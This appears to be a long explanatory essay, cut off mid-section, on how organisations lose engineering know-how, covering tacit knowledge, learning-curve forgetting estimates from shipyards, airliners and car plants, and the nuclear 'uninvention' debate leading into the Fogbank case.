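# How engineering knowledge is lost when a programme ends and its people retire or die

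## What engineers know that the files do not record

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still do and explain through its people, records, tools and suppliers. In a large engineering programme, such as a rocket, a class of submarine, a nuclear warhead or a power reactor, thousands of people build up that memory over years of design, testing and manufacture. When the programme stops, the people, records, tools and suppliers disperse at different rates. The organisation archives drawings or throws them away. Suppliers turn to other work. The engineers and machinists take new jobs, retire and eventually die. If the organisation later needs to repair the product or make more of it, it may have an existing example and most of the paperwork but still be unable to produce another.

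In January 2021 a reporter asked Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, whether the Air Force could once again extend the life of the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, instead of buying its successor. Richard said it could not. In the transcript, the Defense Writers Group's *Admiral Charles R. Richard* (2021), he recalls a visit to Hill Air Force Base to look at a missile "so old that in some cases the drawings don't exist anymore". Other drawings survived, he said, but were "like six generations behind the industry standard". His next sentence is garbled in the transcript, but according to Defense One (2021) he said that nobody still working could understand the drawings, and that the people who once could were "not alive anymore".

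Richard was arguing for a new missile and gave no count of the missing drawings, so his remark is decent evidence that some are missing but poor evidence of how many. He also told the same reporters that his forces had remained fully mission capable throughout the pandemic. The two statements are compatible, because an organisation with manuals, spares and trained crews can maintain a machine for decades after losing the ability to build one.

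### Knowing and telling

A drawing records explicit knowledge, which people can write down and someone who never met the author can use. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working with those who have it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the later argument about the idea concerns whether such knowledge can be put into words.

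The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of how she does it. Polanyi argued that we are aware of the whole performance by attending to it, and of its parts by relying on them. We cannot attend to a part and rely on it at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and an expert who stops to describe each movement is no longer performing the skill in the ordinary way.

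Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that this may help in training, but he argued that a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of combining them. He also accepted that people teach skills, but he argued that instruction always leaves a gap. The pupil has to close it by his own effort, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to tell him. He thought expert judgement worked the same way. Doctors learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, under supervision, and textbooks listing the symptoms do not replace that.

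Polanyi had political reasons for his interest in tacit knowledge. As Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi feared state planning of science, and no ministry could possess know-how that existed only in researchers. These reasons do not count against the idea, but they may help to explain why he focused on what people cannot say and was less interested in what they could have said but never did.

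### Four kinds of missing knowledge

That second category matters a great deal to an organisation trying to recover a lost technique. Sorting missing knowledge into four kinds helps.

Unrecorded details are things that somebody knew and could have written down but did not. For example, a grandmother's recipe card may give an oven temperature but leave out that her oven runs hot. Tacit skill, in Polanyi's sense, is know-how that written instructions cannot fully convey. You can read a careful account of how to knead dough until it feels right and still not know what right feels like. Unrecognised details make a product work without its makers knowing that they matter. A family's bread may rise well for years because of yeast in an old wooden trough, then fail in a new steel one. Lost or unreadable records are documents that someone threw away or that nobody can now open or interpret, such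 as a wedding video on a tape that no machine in the house will play.

| Kind | How an organisation loses it | What may bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded detail | The person who knew it leaves, dies or forgets | Asking in time; afterwards, notebooks, photographs and surviving parts |
| Tacit skill | Nobody practises it, and the last practitioners leave no pupils | Working beside someone who still has it; otherwise trial and error |
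| Unrecognised detail | A supplier, material, building or habit changes, sometimes with staff and files intact | Comparing the old product and process with the new, and testing each difference |
| Lost or unreadable record | Disposal, damage, or an obsolete format or notation | Finding another copy, or someone who remembers the notation; measuring the object itself |

Choosing the wrong remedy wastes time that an organisation may not have. Interviewing a retired engineer can recover many unrecorded details but does much less to preserve a skill. It will not directly reveal a detail that went unrecognised, because the engineer does not know there is anything to mention. The makers of Fogbank, a classified material in American warheads, had this problem when they restarted production.

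Complete records can mislead too. Drawings show the product as designed, which can differ from the product as built because workers make changes on the shop floor. Suppose a bracket hits a pipe and a fitter files off the corner. To get that change onto the drawing, someone must raise a request, an engineer must check it against the neighbouring parts, and the drawing office must reissue the sheet to everyone who holds a copy. When the delivery date is close and the same fitter will work on the next unit, it is easier to leave a pencil note or tell the night shift. This causes no problems while the fitter stays, but decades later the hardware differs from the drawings and nobody remembers why, as happened with the F-1 engines of the Saturn V moon rocket.

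### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied people trying to pass on a new technique while its inventors were alive, still working and mostly willing to receive visitors. His findings are a useful baseline for cases where the inventors are no longer available.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to copy the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. At ordinary air pressure, an electric discharge through a gas tends to collapse into an arc, but a laser needs a uniform discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by firing pulses too short for an arc to form across the axis of the beam, and announced its success in 1970. The device was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, and it was easy to tell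 whether a copy worked.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, which included preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles, but none had succeeded. Laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved someone moving for longer than a visit. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser of its own. Collins twice heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one.

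This was partly because authors held things back. A member of the inventing laboratory told Collins that a published article shows that you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". University groups, wary of rivals, answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Complete openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders did not fully understand their own device. One of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

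Collins gave the plainest example much later, in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021). A circuit diagram shows which components connect, but not how far apart they should be. People working from the diagram put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was so long that its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen it done that way.

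Builders also took trouble over the exact shape of the electrodes, which hardly mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved profile and gave the impression that the machining tolerances must be tight. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins reckoned that talking to each other would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Someone who inherited only the files would have worked hard on the curve and overlooked the lead.

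The study covered a handful of laboratories and one device, which was so new that few of the scientists could have learned the craft as students. Collins said that the case was untypical and that he had chosen it because the tacit part was easy to see. He also stopped short of claiming that nobody could ever build the laser from print. The early articles were mostly claims to priority and very different from the build records of a missile or a submarine. A production programme with good records ought to do better than these laboratories did, and the later cases are the place to judge how much better.

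*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists at Moscow State University measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. They reported values of up to 400 million, which no Western laboratory could match for some twenty years. The skill lay in hanging the crystal from a loop of thread or wire so that it lost almost no energy to the suspension. In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The group then tried twenty different suspensions on a crystal the Russian had left behind, only to learn from him that he had misremembered how good it was. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of joint work the group measured more than 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford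 with no Russian present. The Glasgow group acquired the skill after two visits from someone who already had it, which an organisation cannot arrange once its last practitioner has died.

### Unsaid, in the body, or in the group

Collins later decided that he had been conflating different kinds of tacit knowledge. He separated three kinds in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and restated them in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* in 2011.

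Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but has not been, because somebody is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise that the other person needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and is knowledge of what its members would accept. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the work, but judging how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on sharing the standards of the people it is for. An inspector deciding whether a blemish on a casting is harmless is arguably doing something similar. If so, a factory can lose that knowledge by dispersing a team, even if all its members are still alive.

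Collins holds that people could, in principle, make the unsaid (relational) and bodily kinds explicit. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, in which the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. No cyclist can use it on the road, but a fast enough robot might. Collins foresees no way to make collective knowledge explicit. He also conceded that much of what the laser builders had lacked was only relational. The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner because each requires spending time with someone who knows.

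The short lead is harder to classify than Collins allowed. The philosopher Tim Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that some early builders copied a short lead from an existing laser without anyone knowing that its length mattered. He asks in what sense something nobody knew could be knowledge. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to keep unrecognised details separate from tacit skill. These details are facts about the product and the process, so that is where to look for them.

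### Unwritten or unwritable

The economists Cowan, David and Foray argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that much of what is called tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has found it worth paying to write down. If they are right, a firm that loses a technique has usually made a poor decision about documentation, and spending more on it would have prevented the loss.

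History gives them some support. Dennis notes that builders of early cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often failed unless they could hire one of Ernest Lawrence's students from Berkeley, despite all the papers Lawrence's group had published. Companies can now buy a sophisticated accelerator. Each laboratory once depended on a single technician with "golden hands" for the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, and laboratories now buy a machine for it. What counts as tacit clearly changes with time. In both examples, though, a good part of the skill went into equipment rather than onto paper. A laboratory that buys the machine relies on its manufacturer, and loses that part of its knowledge if the manufacturer closes.

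Tsoukas (2002) objects from the opposite direction. In his view, new knowledge arises when dealings with other people change how a skilled person performs, not when tacit knowledge is made explicit, so no amount of spending on documentation would capture all of it.

Collins came across an experiment in progress that could decide between the two positions. By 1974 a journal had published an unusually full article on building a TEA laser, with scale drawings, coordinates, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university group set out to build the laser from the article. They first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to machine the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out.

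The telephone call spoiled it as a test. A clean version would give competent strangers the fullest possible instructions and forbid all contact. If they succeeded, the knowledge was only unwritten. Failure would be less conclusive, because the instructions might just have been incomplete. The strangers would then visit, both sides would write down whatever the visit changed, and a third group would get the amended text. The economists are right about that technique if later groups need no visit, but Polanyi's account looks better if every group still needs one, however long the text becomes. A manufacturer could do the same before closing a production line, by sending the build file to another site and asking for one finished unit. The strangers' mistakes would show what the file lacks while the people who can supply it are still employed.

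## How fast know-how fades when production stops or people leave

The faster a manufacturer's people lose their know-how, the sooner it needs to test its build file on strangers. Economists have mostly used labour hours to measure this loss. Factories record the hours that go into each ship or aircraft, and researchers look at how that number changes when output drops or workers leave. Hours are a narrow measure of know-how, but the records cover unit after unit for years, and most kinds of skill have no records this extensive.

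### The standard model

In 1936 T. P. Wright published figures showing that the labour needed for each airframe fell as the total number built rose. Engineers turned this into the "20 per cent learning curve", in which labour per airframe falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright was careful not to call it a learning curve, although the idea had figured in military procurement for at least a decade. His caution was sensible, because hours can also fall when a firm buys better machines.

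Economists usually write the curve like this:

hours per unit = *a* × *K*^(−*b*)

*K* is accumulated experience, counted in units built. The constant *a* is the number of hours a unit takes when *K* is 1, in effect the hours for the first unit. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the hours fall as *K* grows. Doubling *K* multiplies the hours by 2^(−*b*), so if each doubling cuts the hours by 20 per cent, 2^(−*b*) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32.

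In the simplest version *K* is the number of units ever built, so a plane finished twenty years ago counts for as much as one finished last month. To allow for organisational forgetting, economists add a second equation:

*K* next period = λ*K* + units built this period

λ (lambda) is the share of experience that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation loses no experience. If it is 0.6 a year, the organisation loses 40 per cent of its experience each year and has to replace it by building more.

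If a product's first unit needs a million hours of labour, the 20 per cent curve brings labour down to about 227,000 hours per unit once the organisation has 100 units' worth of experience (ignoring anything it forgot along the way). If the line then closes for three years, with λ at 0.6 a year, the remaining experience is 100 × 0.6³, or about 22 units, and the next unit takes about 372,000 hours. That is 64 per cent more than before the gap, though still far less than the first unit took. At 40 units a year after reopening, the line needs about three years to bring labour per unit back to within 6 per cent of its level before the gap.

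Forgetting also limits how efficient a running line can become. Experience, *K*, stops growing when it reaches the annual output divided by (1 − λ), because each year's output then only replaces what the organisation loses. On the same assumptions, a line building 40 units a year levels off at 100 units' worth of experience. A line building 20 a year levels off at 50 and needs 25 per cent more labour for each unit, indefinitely. At one unit a year the limit is 2.5, and every unit takes about three-quarters of the hours of the first. I would not take that last figure literally for something like a submarine, because a single hull contains thousands of similar welds, which give its builders plenty of practice within one unit. The general point still holds if λ is anywhere near 0.6, so the conclusion depends heavily on the value of λ.

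### Ships and airliners

The best-known early estimate comes from American shipyards in the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used monthly records from 16 yards that built Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessel. They modelled each yard's output from its labour, building berths and accumulated experience, and estimated that a yard kept about 75 per cent of its experience from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75). At that rate, a yard would have about 3 per cent of its experience left after a year without production.

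Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built new data on the same programme from primary sources in the US National Archives, which let him allow for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building. A yard that moves to an unfamiliar ship will need more hours even if nobody has forgotten anything, and a model that leaves out the change may count the extra hours as forgetting. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

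The same shipyards can yield estimates of both 3 per cent and nearly 100 per cent, partly because learning and forgetting are hard to tell apart when output is steady. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) gives the example of data that would fit a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting about as well as a 25 per cent learning rate with 5 per cent forgetting. To separate the two, researchers need a factory whose output rose and fell sharply.

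Benkard studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at a rate of 4 to 42 a year, and gave him the direct labour hours for each plane, of which he could use the data for 238. The hours covered making parts, assembly and flight testing at Lockheed's California plants, but not the wings and other large sections that subcontractors supplied. The hours per plane fell until plane 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then started to rise, whereas on an ordinary learning curve they would not.

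Benkard checked explanations other than forgetting. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but the later peak in hours came in March 1980, when output was high again. A machinists' strike at the end of 1977 came during a slump, when there was little work to disrupt. Adding one parameter for forgetting to the ordinary learning curve explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the curve alone had not.

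He also had to allow for efficiency raising output, as well as output raising efficiency, because a firm whose planes are getting cheaper to build may cut prices, sell more and speed up the line. He therefore used changes in output that he could trace to things outside Lockheed's control, such as world economic growth and the price of oil.

His preferred estimate of λ was 0.96 a month, so about 61 per cent of experience survives a year. The model behind this estimate also allowed for a shorter variant, the L-1011-500, which Lockheed introduced in 1978. Only about 70 per cent of the experience of building one version carried over to the other, so the first -500 needed roughly 25 per cent more labour than another standard plane would have. When Benkard left out the variant's effect, the monthly estimate fell to 0.952, or about 55 per cent a year. The difference is modest, but it is the kind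 of error Thompson worried about in the shipyards.

Much of the loss probably came from moving people around. Under Lockheed's agreement with the machinists' union, senior workers could move up into vacancies, and in a layoff they could displace junior ones, who displaced others in turn. One opening could affect as many as ten jobs. Lockheed could therefore lose experience without any individual forgetting much, because people were no longer doing the jobs they had practised. Executives told Benkard that they avoided changing a production process once it was running, even to improve it, because changes disrupted workers' routines.

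Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disputed this reading. Two of the three had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they began with strikes on the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. During a strike the usual workers stop practising, but supervisors and managers take their places on the line. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon went back to normal. The economists then modelled the cost of each MD-80 using strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft as variables. They included grounded aircraft because an airline with a grounded plane may ask the manufacturer to take a part from an unfinished one. The model tracked actual costs closely, including a rise that others might have blamed on forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting mattered less there too. In their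 published article, *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (2012), they conclude that these simpler explanations explain costs at least as well as forgetting does.

Benkard had also tested the strike and found only a small, statistically insignificant effect, so for the L-1011 the dispute is mainly about parts shortages. The critics had no Lockheed records of shortages and used a substitute measure, so their case is weaker for the L-1011 than for the MD-80. A strike is also a mild test of forgetting, because the managers and tools stay in place and most of the strikers come back.

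The table puts the competing estimates through the earlier example, a line that stops for three years with 100 units' worth of experience.

| Assumption | Experience left after one idle year | Experience left after three idle years | Hours per unit, against those before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 0.6 a year, 20% curve | 60% | 22 units | 1.6 times |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple's 0.75 a month, 20% curve | 3% | 0.003 units | 28 times |
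| Benkard's 0.96 a month, 20% curve | 61% | 23 units | 1.6 times |
| Benkard's 0.96 a month, his own steeper curve | 61% | 23 units | 2.5 times |
| Thompson's lower limit: no forgetting | 100% | 100 units | No change |

The second row gives an absurd result, because the restarted line takes more than six times as long to build a unit as it took to build its first, although the drawings and at least some of the tools would still exist. So a monthly rate that fits a shipyard working at full capacity cannot hold through years of idleness, and presumably people lose some of their experience quickly and keep the rest for much longer. The fourth row uses the exponent that Benkard estimated, about 0.63. Once he included forgetting in the model, he needed a steeper learning curve to fit the same data, so anyone who combines his retention rate with the old 20 per cent rule will underestimate the effect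 of a gap.

Neither the TriStar nor the Liberty ship data contain a long stop followed by a restart. Lockheed still built four TriStars in its slowest year. The closest case in Benkard's paper is a footnote about Lockheed's P-3 naval patrol plane, whose production moved to a new site twice. The move during a production run had a disastrous effect on the programme, while the move between two runs had very little effect. One reading is that a firm already expects to retrain people after a break, so moving the factory at the same time adds little disruption. It is hard to conclude more from only two moves.

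### What a car plant keeps

In the TriStar model, experience grows only when the firm builds planes, and Benkard assumed that workers hold most of it. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, had unusually good data for checking whether workers hold most of the experience in a car plant. The plant had just redesigned its car and reorganised its assembly line, so workers were starting almost from scratch. Its software logged problems at several hundred steps on each of nearly 200,000 cars built over one year. Average defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks, then gradually to about 10.

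Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift had fewer defects than the first from the start, and over the year its rate was 5 to 10 per cent lower. If the experience had been mainly in the first shift's skills and memories, the new workers should have started with a defect rate close to that of the early days. The same stations tended to have problems on both shifts, although different people worked at them. Absences also had little effect. In a simulation that held them at the level of the plant's better days, defects fell by about 1 per cent.

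This suggests that much of what the plant had learned was in its tools, its layout and the way managers found and fixed problems. But when the plant introduced a new variant of the car, defects on it started high again, and defects on the original model also rose for a while, in one case by almost 30 per cent. The equipment and procedures that had helped the second shift so much evidently did not transfer fully to a different product.

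Levitt and colleagues estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of accumulated experience is lost each week. At that rate, a 45-week model year without production would leave between 3 and 20 per cent of it. But adding forgetting to their equation barely improved its fit, so the estimate deserves little weight. They also found that defects were about 6 per cent higher on Mondays than on the best day of the week. That could be forgetting over the weekend, though people may work badly on Mondays for other reasons.

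In the published version of their study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) describe workers as an important channel for learning but conclude that most of the knowledge did not stay with them. This is reassuring for an organisation that loses some of its staff while the factory keeps running. It is much less so when a programme ends, because the organisation then usually scraps the tools, reassigns the managers and clears the building as well. The plant they studied could also build 2,000 or more cars a week on one shift, which gave managers many chances to spot a recurring fault, and its software recorded every fault. Low-volume programmes lack these features. Lockheed took seven to fifteen months to build a TriStar, and a worker could spend four weeks on one assembly and not see the same task again for some time.

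Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit, and used their past successes and past failures separately to predict how later launches would go. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. This is probably because a failed launch leads to an investigation, which produces changed parts, new checks and written reports that remain after the people involved have left, whereas after a success people tend to go on to the next launch without writing down why it worked.

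This means that experience is not all of one kind, although the standard model represents it with a single *K*. A team with a long run of successes may have built up mostly the kind that fades faster. Failure is still not a sensible way to preserve know-how, and launch organisations differ in many ways besides their record of failures. In 2026 NASA gave the fading of skills between launches as a reason for flying its moon rocket more often.

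### Losing practice and losing people

When an organisation stops production, it loses experience because some people leave and those who stay get rusty. Records for a whole firm cannot separate these two effects. David and Brachet (2011) point out in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* that the standard model counts the past work of someone who resigned years ago as if that person still worked there.

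In their model, the people who stay keep a share λ of what they knew in the previous period. The firm keeps a share γ (gamma) of the experience of those who have left, perhaps because they trained colleagues or wrote things down. μ (mu) is the value to the firm of a new employee's recent work relative to the same amount of work by an established one. If the two are worth the same (μ = 1), turnover accounts for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) of the total forgetting, and rustiness among those who stay accounts for the rest. With assumed figures, if stayers keep 90 per cent of their experience and the firm keeps 70 per cent of what leavers knew, turnover accounts for 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds.

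David and Brachet estimated how much organisational forgetting comes from staff turnover and how much from the decay of individual skill. They used records of ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, which could be linked to particular paramedics. Turnover contributed twice as much as skill decay. If that held elsewhere, keeping people would matter more than refresher training, which addresses only skill decay.

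I doubt that the ratio applies widely. An ambulance company has to send whichever crew is closest, so it cannot match its most experienced people to the hardest cases, and little of a paramedic's judgement can be stored in equipment or procedures. The car plant is at the other extreme. A factory making a few complicated things a year probably falls between the two, closer to the ambulance company for hand work such as welding and closer to the car plant where a machine controls the result.

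### What sudden deaths reveal

Turnover studies are also hard to interpret because people rarely leave at random. Good engineers may see a programme failing and leave early, or managers may let the weakest staff go first. If output then falls, it is hard to know whether the departures caused the fall or the other way round. Studies of unexpected deaths avoid most of this problem, because the timing of a fatal accident or heart attack has little to do with how the project is going.

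In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent academic life scientists who died suddenly while still active, comparing their co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died. The bereaved co-authors' publication rate, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a co-author's research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked near each other. The co-authors therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas that nearby colleagues in other fields could not replace.

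Among inventors the loss was larger. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012 and found inventors who had died prematurely. They compared these inventors' co-inventors with those of matched living inventors. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' co-inventors were earning about 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by about 15 per cent. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, and general disruption at the firm did not explain it. This fits with the idea that two people who work together build up something that neither can take to a new partner, and that an exit interview with the survivor would not recover.

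Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used social security records to compare ordinary German firms where an employee had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had died. The records covered about 34,000 such deaths. On average, the remaining workers' wages and their chances of staying were higher for several years after a death. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good replacement would have no reason to pay its existing staff more. Wages rose for colleagues in the same occupation as the person who had died. When that person was a manager or highly skilled, wages fell for people in other occupations, presumably because their work was worth less without that person. The response was stronger where few outsiders in the same line of work were available to hire, as is usual for a discontinued rocket engine or a warhead component.

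These three studies are better evidence about the loss of a person than anything in the learning-curve literature, and the effects they find are real but mostly modest. On average, losing one person is survivable, but the average can hide rare, severe losses. Suppose one employee in 500 is the only person who knows why a part needs a particular rinse before bonding. About 68 of the 34,000 deaths would be of such people. Each of their firms might have to stop making the part, and the average across all the deaths would hardly change.

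Wages, patents and publications measure how well people are doing in general, not whether a firm can still make a particular product. Hours per unit is a closer measure, but a production line that never restarts makes no units, so it doesn't appear in the data. The studies of forgetting therefore describe only organisations that kept producing or managed to restart.

In the standard model, any loss of experience makes the next unit slower, and more practice always makes up for it. This is roughly right for a riveter who is out of practice, but not for a process missing a step without which every unit fails inspection, because repeating it only produces more failures. The TriStar data could not have contained many such losses. Lockheed used the same plants, kept the level of subcontracting steady and made few changes to its methods, whereas a programme that restarts after twenty years has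 new suppliers, new buildings and new rules about which chemicals it may use. Any of these changes can remove a detail that nobody had recognised as essential, even if the organisation has kept its staff. A learning curve can help such a programme budget for extra labour once it is making acceptable units, but it can't be used to estimate how long the first one will take.

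## Fogbank and the argument that nuclear weapons could be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost if nobody designed or built any for perhaps two generations. The physics would still be in the textbooks, which is why people often say the bomb cannot be uninvented, but they argued that weapon-makers also depend on tacit knowledge, which dies with its holders if they train no successors. A factory restarting one product can usually hire people who have been making something similar, but a long halt to a whole class of machine would leave no such people to hire. A country could then have all the documents from its old programme and still be unable to copy its old weapons, so it would have to reinvent them.

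This claim is narrower than the word "uninvention" suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people would still know such weapons are possible and that a determined state could build them again, but they thought the work would be slow and large enough that other countries might notice it in time. In August 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, they also urged newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* to use the end of the Cold War to pursue disarmament. Their evidence needs a careful look because they had this political aim.

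### Copies that took longer than the original

The American wartime project began with great confidence in explicit knowledge. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had places for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

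If a good description of a working bomb were enough to build one, countries that had such a description should have moved much faster than the Americans did. The table follows the chronology that MacKenzie published with this argument in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

| Country | Work began | First test | Team included people from an earlier successful project | Team set out to copy an earlier bomb |
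|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people. Officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had done little to reduce the number of experiments, because his staff had to repeat them all.

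More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them later wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. In 1944 British officials had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Britain still took five years to build a bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, and the final design differed from the one the team had meant to copy.

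MacKenzie acknowledged that the dates prove little. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more effort than design, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Governments also gave the work different priorities and budgets. Britain's weapon-makers had trouble getting other departments to release skilled staff. The first tests abroad all seem to have worked, whereas the first two by Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, failed in 1953. If success depended heavily on skills held in one place, one would expect newcomers abroad to have failed more often.

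Iraq is a better test in one respect, because by the 1980s a country could buy much of the equipment that earlier programmes had built for themselves. Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of published literature and a large technical workforce. Inspectors who examined its programme after the 1991 Gulf War found that it still did not have a finished design, and one assessment blamed a lack of skilled personnel. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 explains some of the delay, because it pushed the programme on to a harder route to its material, but it does not explain the unfinished design.

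### Judgement among the designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, about unclassified matters. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told the sociologists that the programs were only approximations and that it took experience to know which results to trust. One designer had tried to put that experience into a classified textbook and gave up. Newcomers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

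Some of this judgement belonged to the group. Parts picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture, and fully testing or discarding every marked part would have cost too much. The production plants therefore sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each blemish mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Collins called this kind of knowledge collective. A single expert might rule on a scratch, but colleagues had trained that expert and could overrule the decision.

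Designers had an obvious reason to stress their judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban would be easier to defend if computers could do the work. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs. That makes the testimony fairly convincing about the sophisticated weapons these people had spent their careers on. It is weaker evidence about simple ones, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a cruder weapon might need much less judgement.

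Interviewees also described what happened when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Without tests, and with some senior staff leaving towards the end of the pause, the laboratories became less able to check their calculations. Older interviewees recalled that people, especially the young ones, came to believe the calculations anyway. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

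The United States ended underground testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore worried about what they called accidental uninvention, in which governments keep their weapons but gradually lose the people who can tell whether a change to a weapon matters. They quoted weapons specialists who said that documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, and that plant workers had learned to fill the gaps. The specialists also listed the problems with remaking an old part: suppliers close, materials change, different people do the work, and new safety rules forbid an old process. Five years after the article appeared, the American weapons agency began a project that ran into most of these problems.

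### Restarting Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on its Trident submarine missiles. The government classifies what the material is and what it is for. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, began a programme to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years, which needed new Fogbank.

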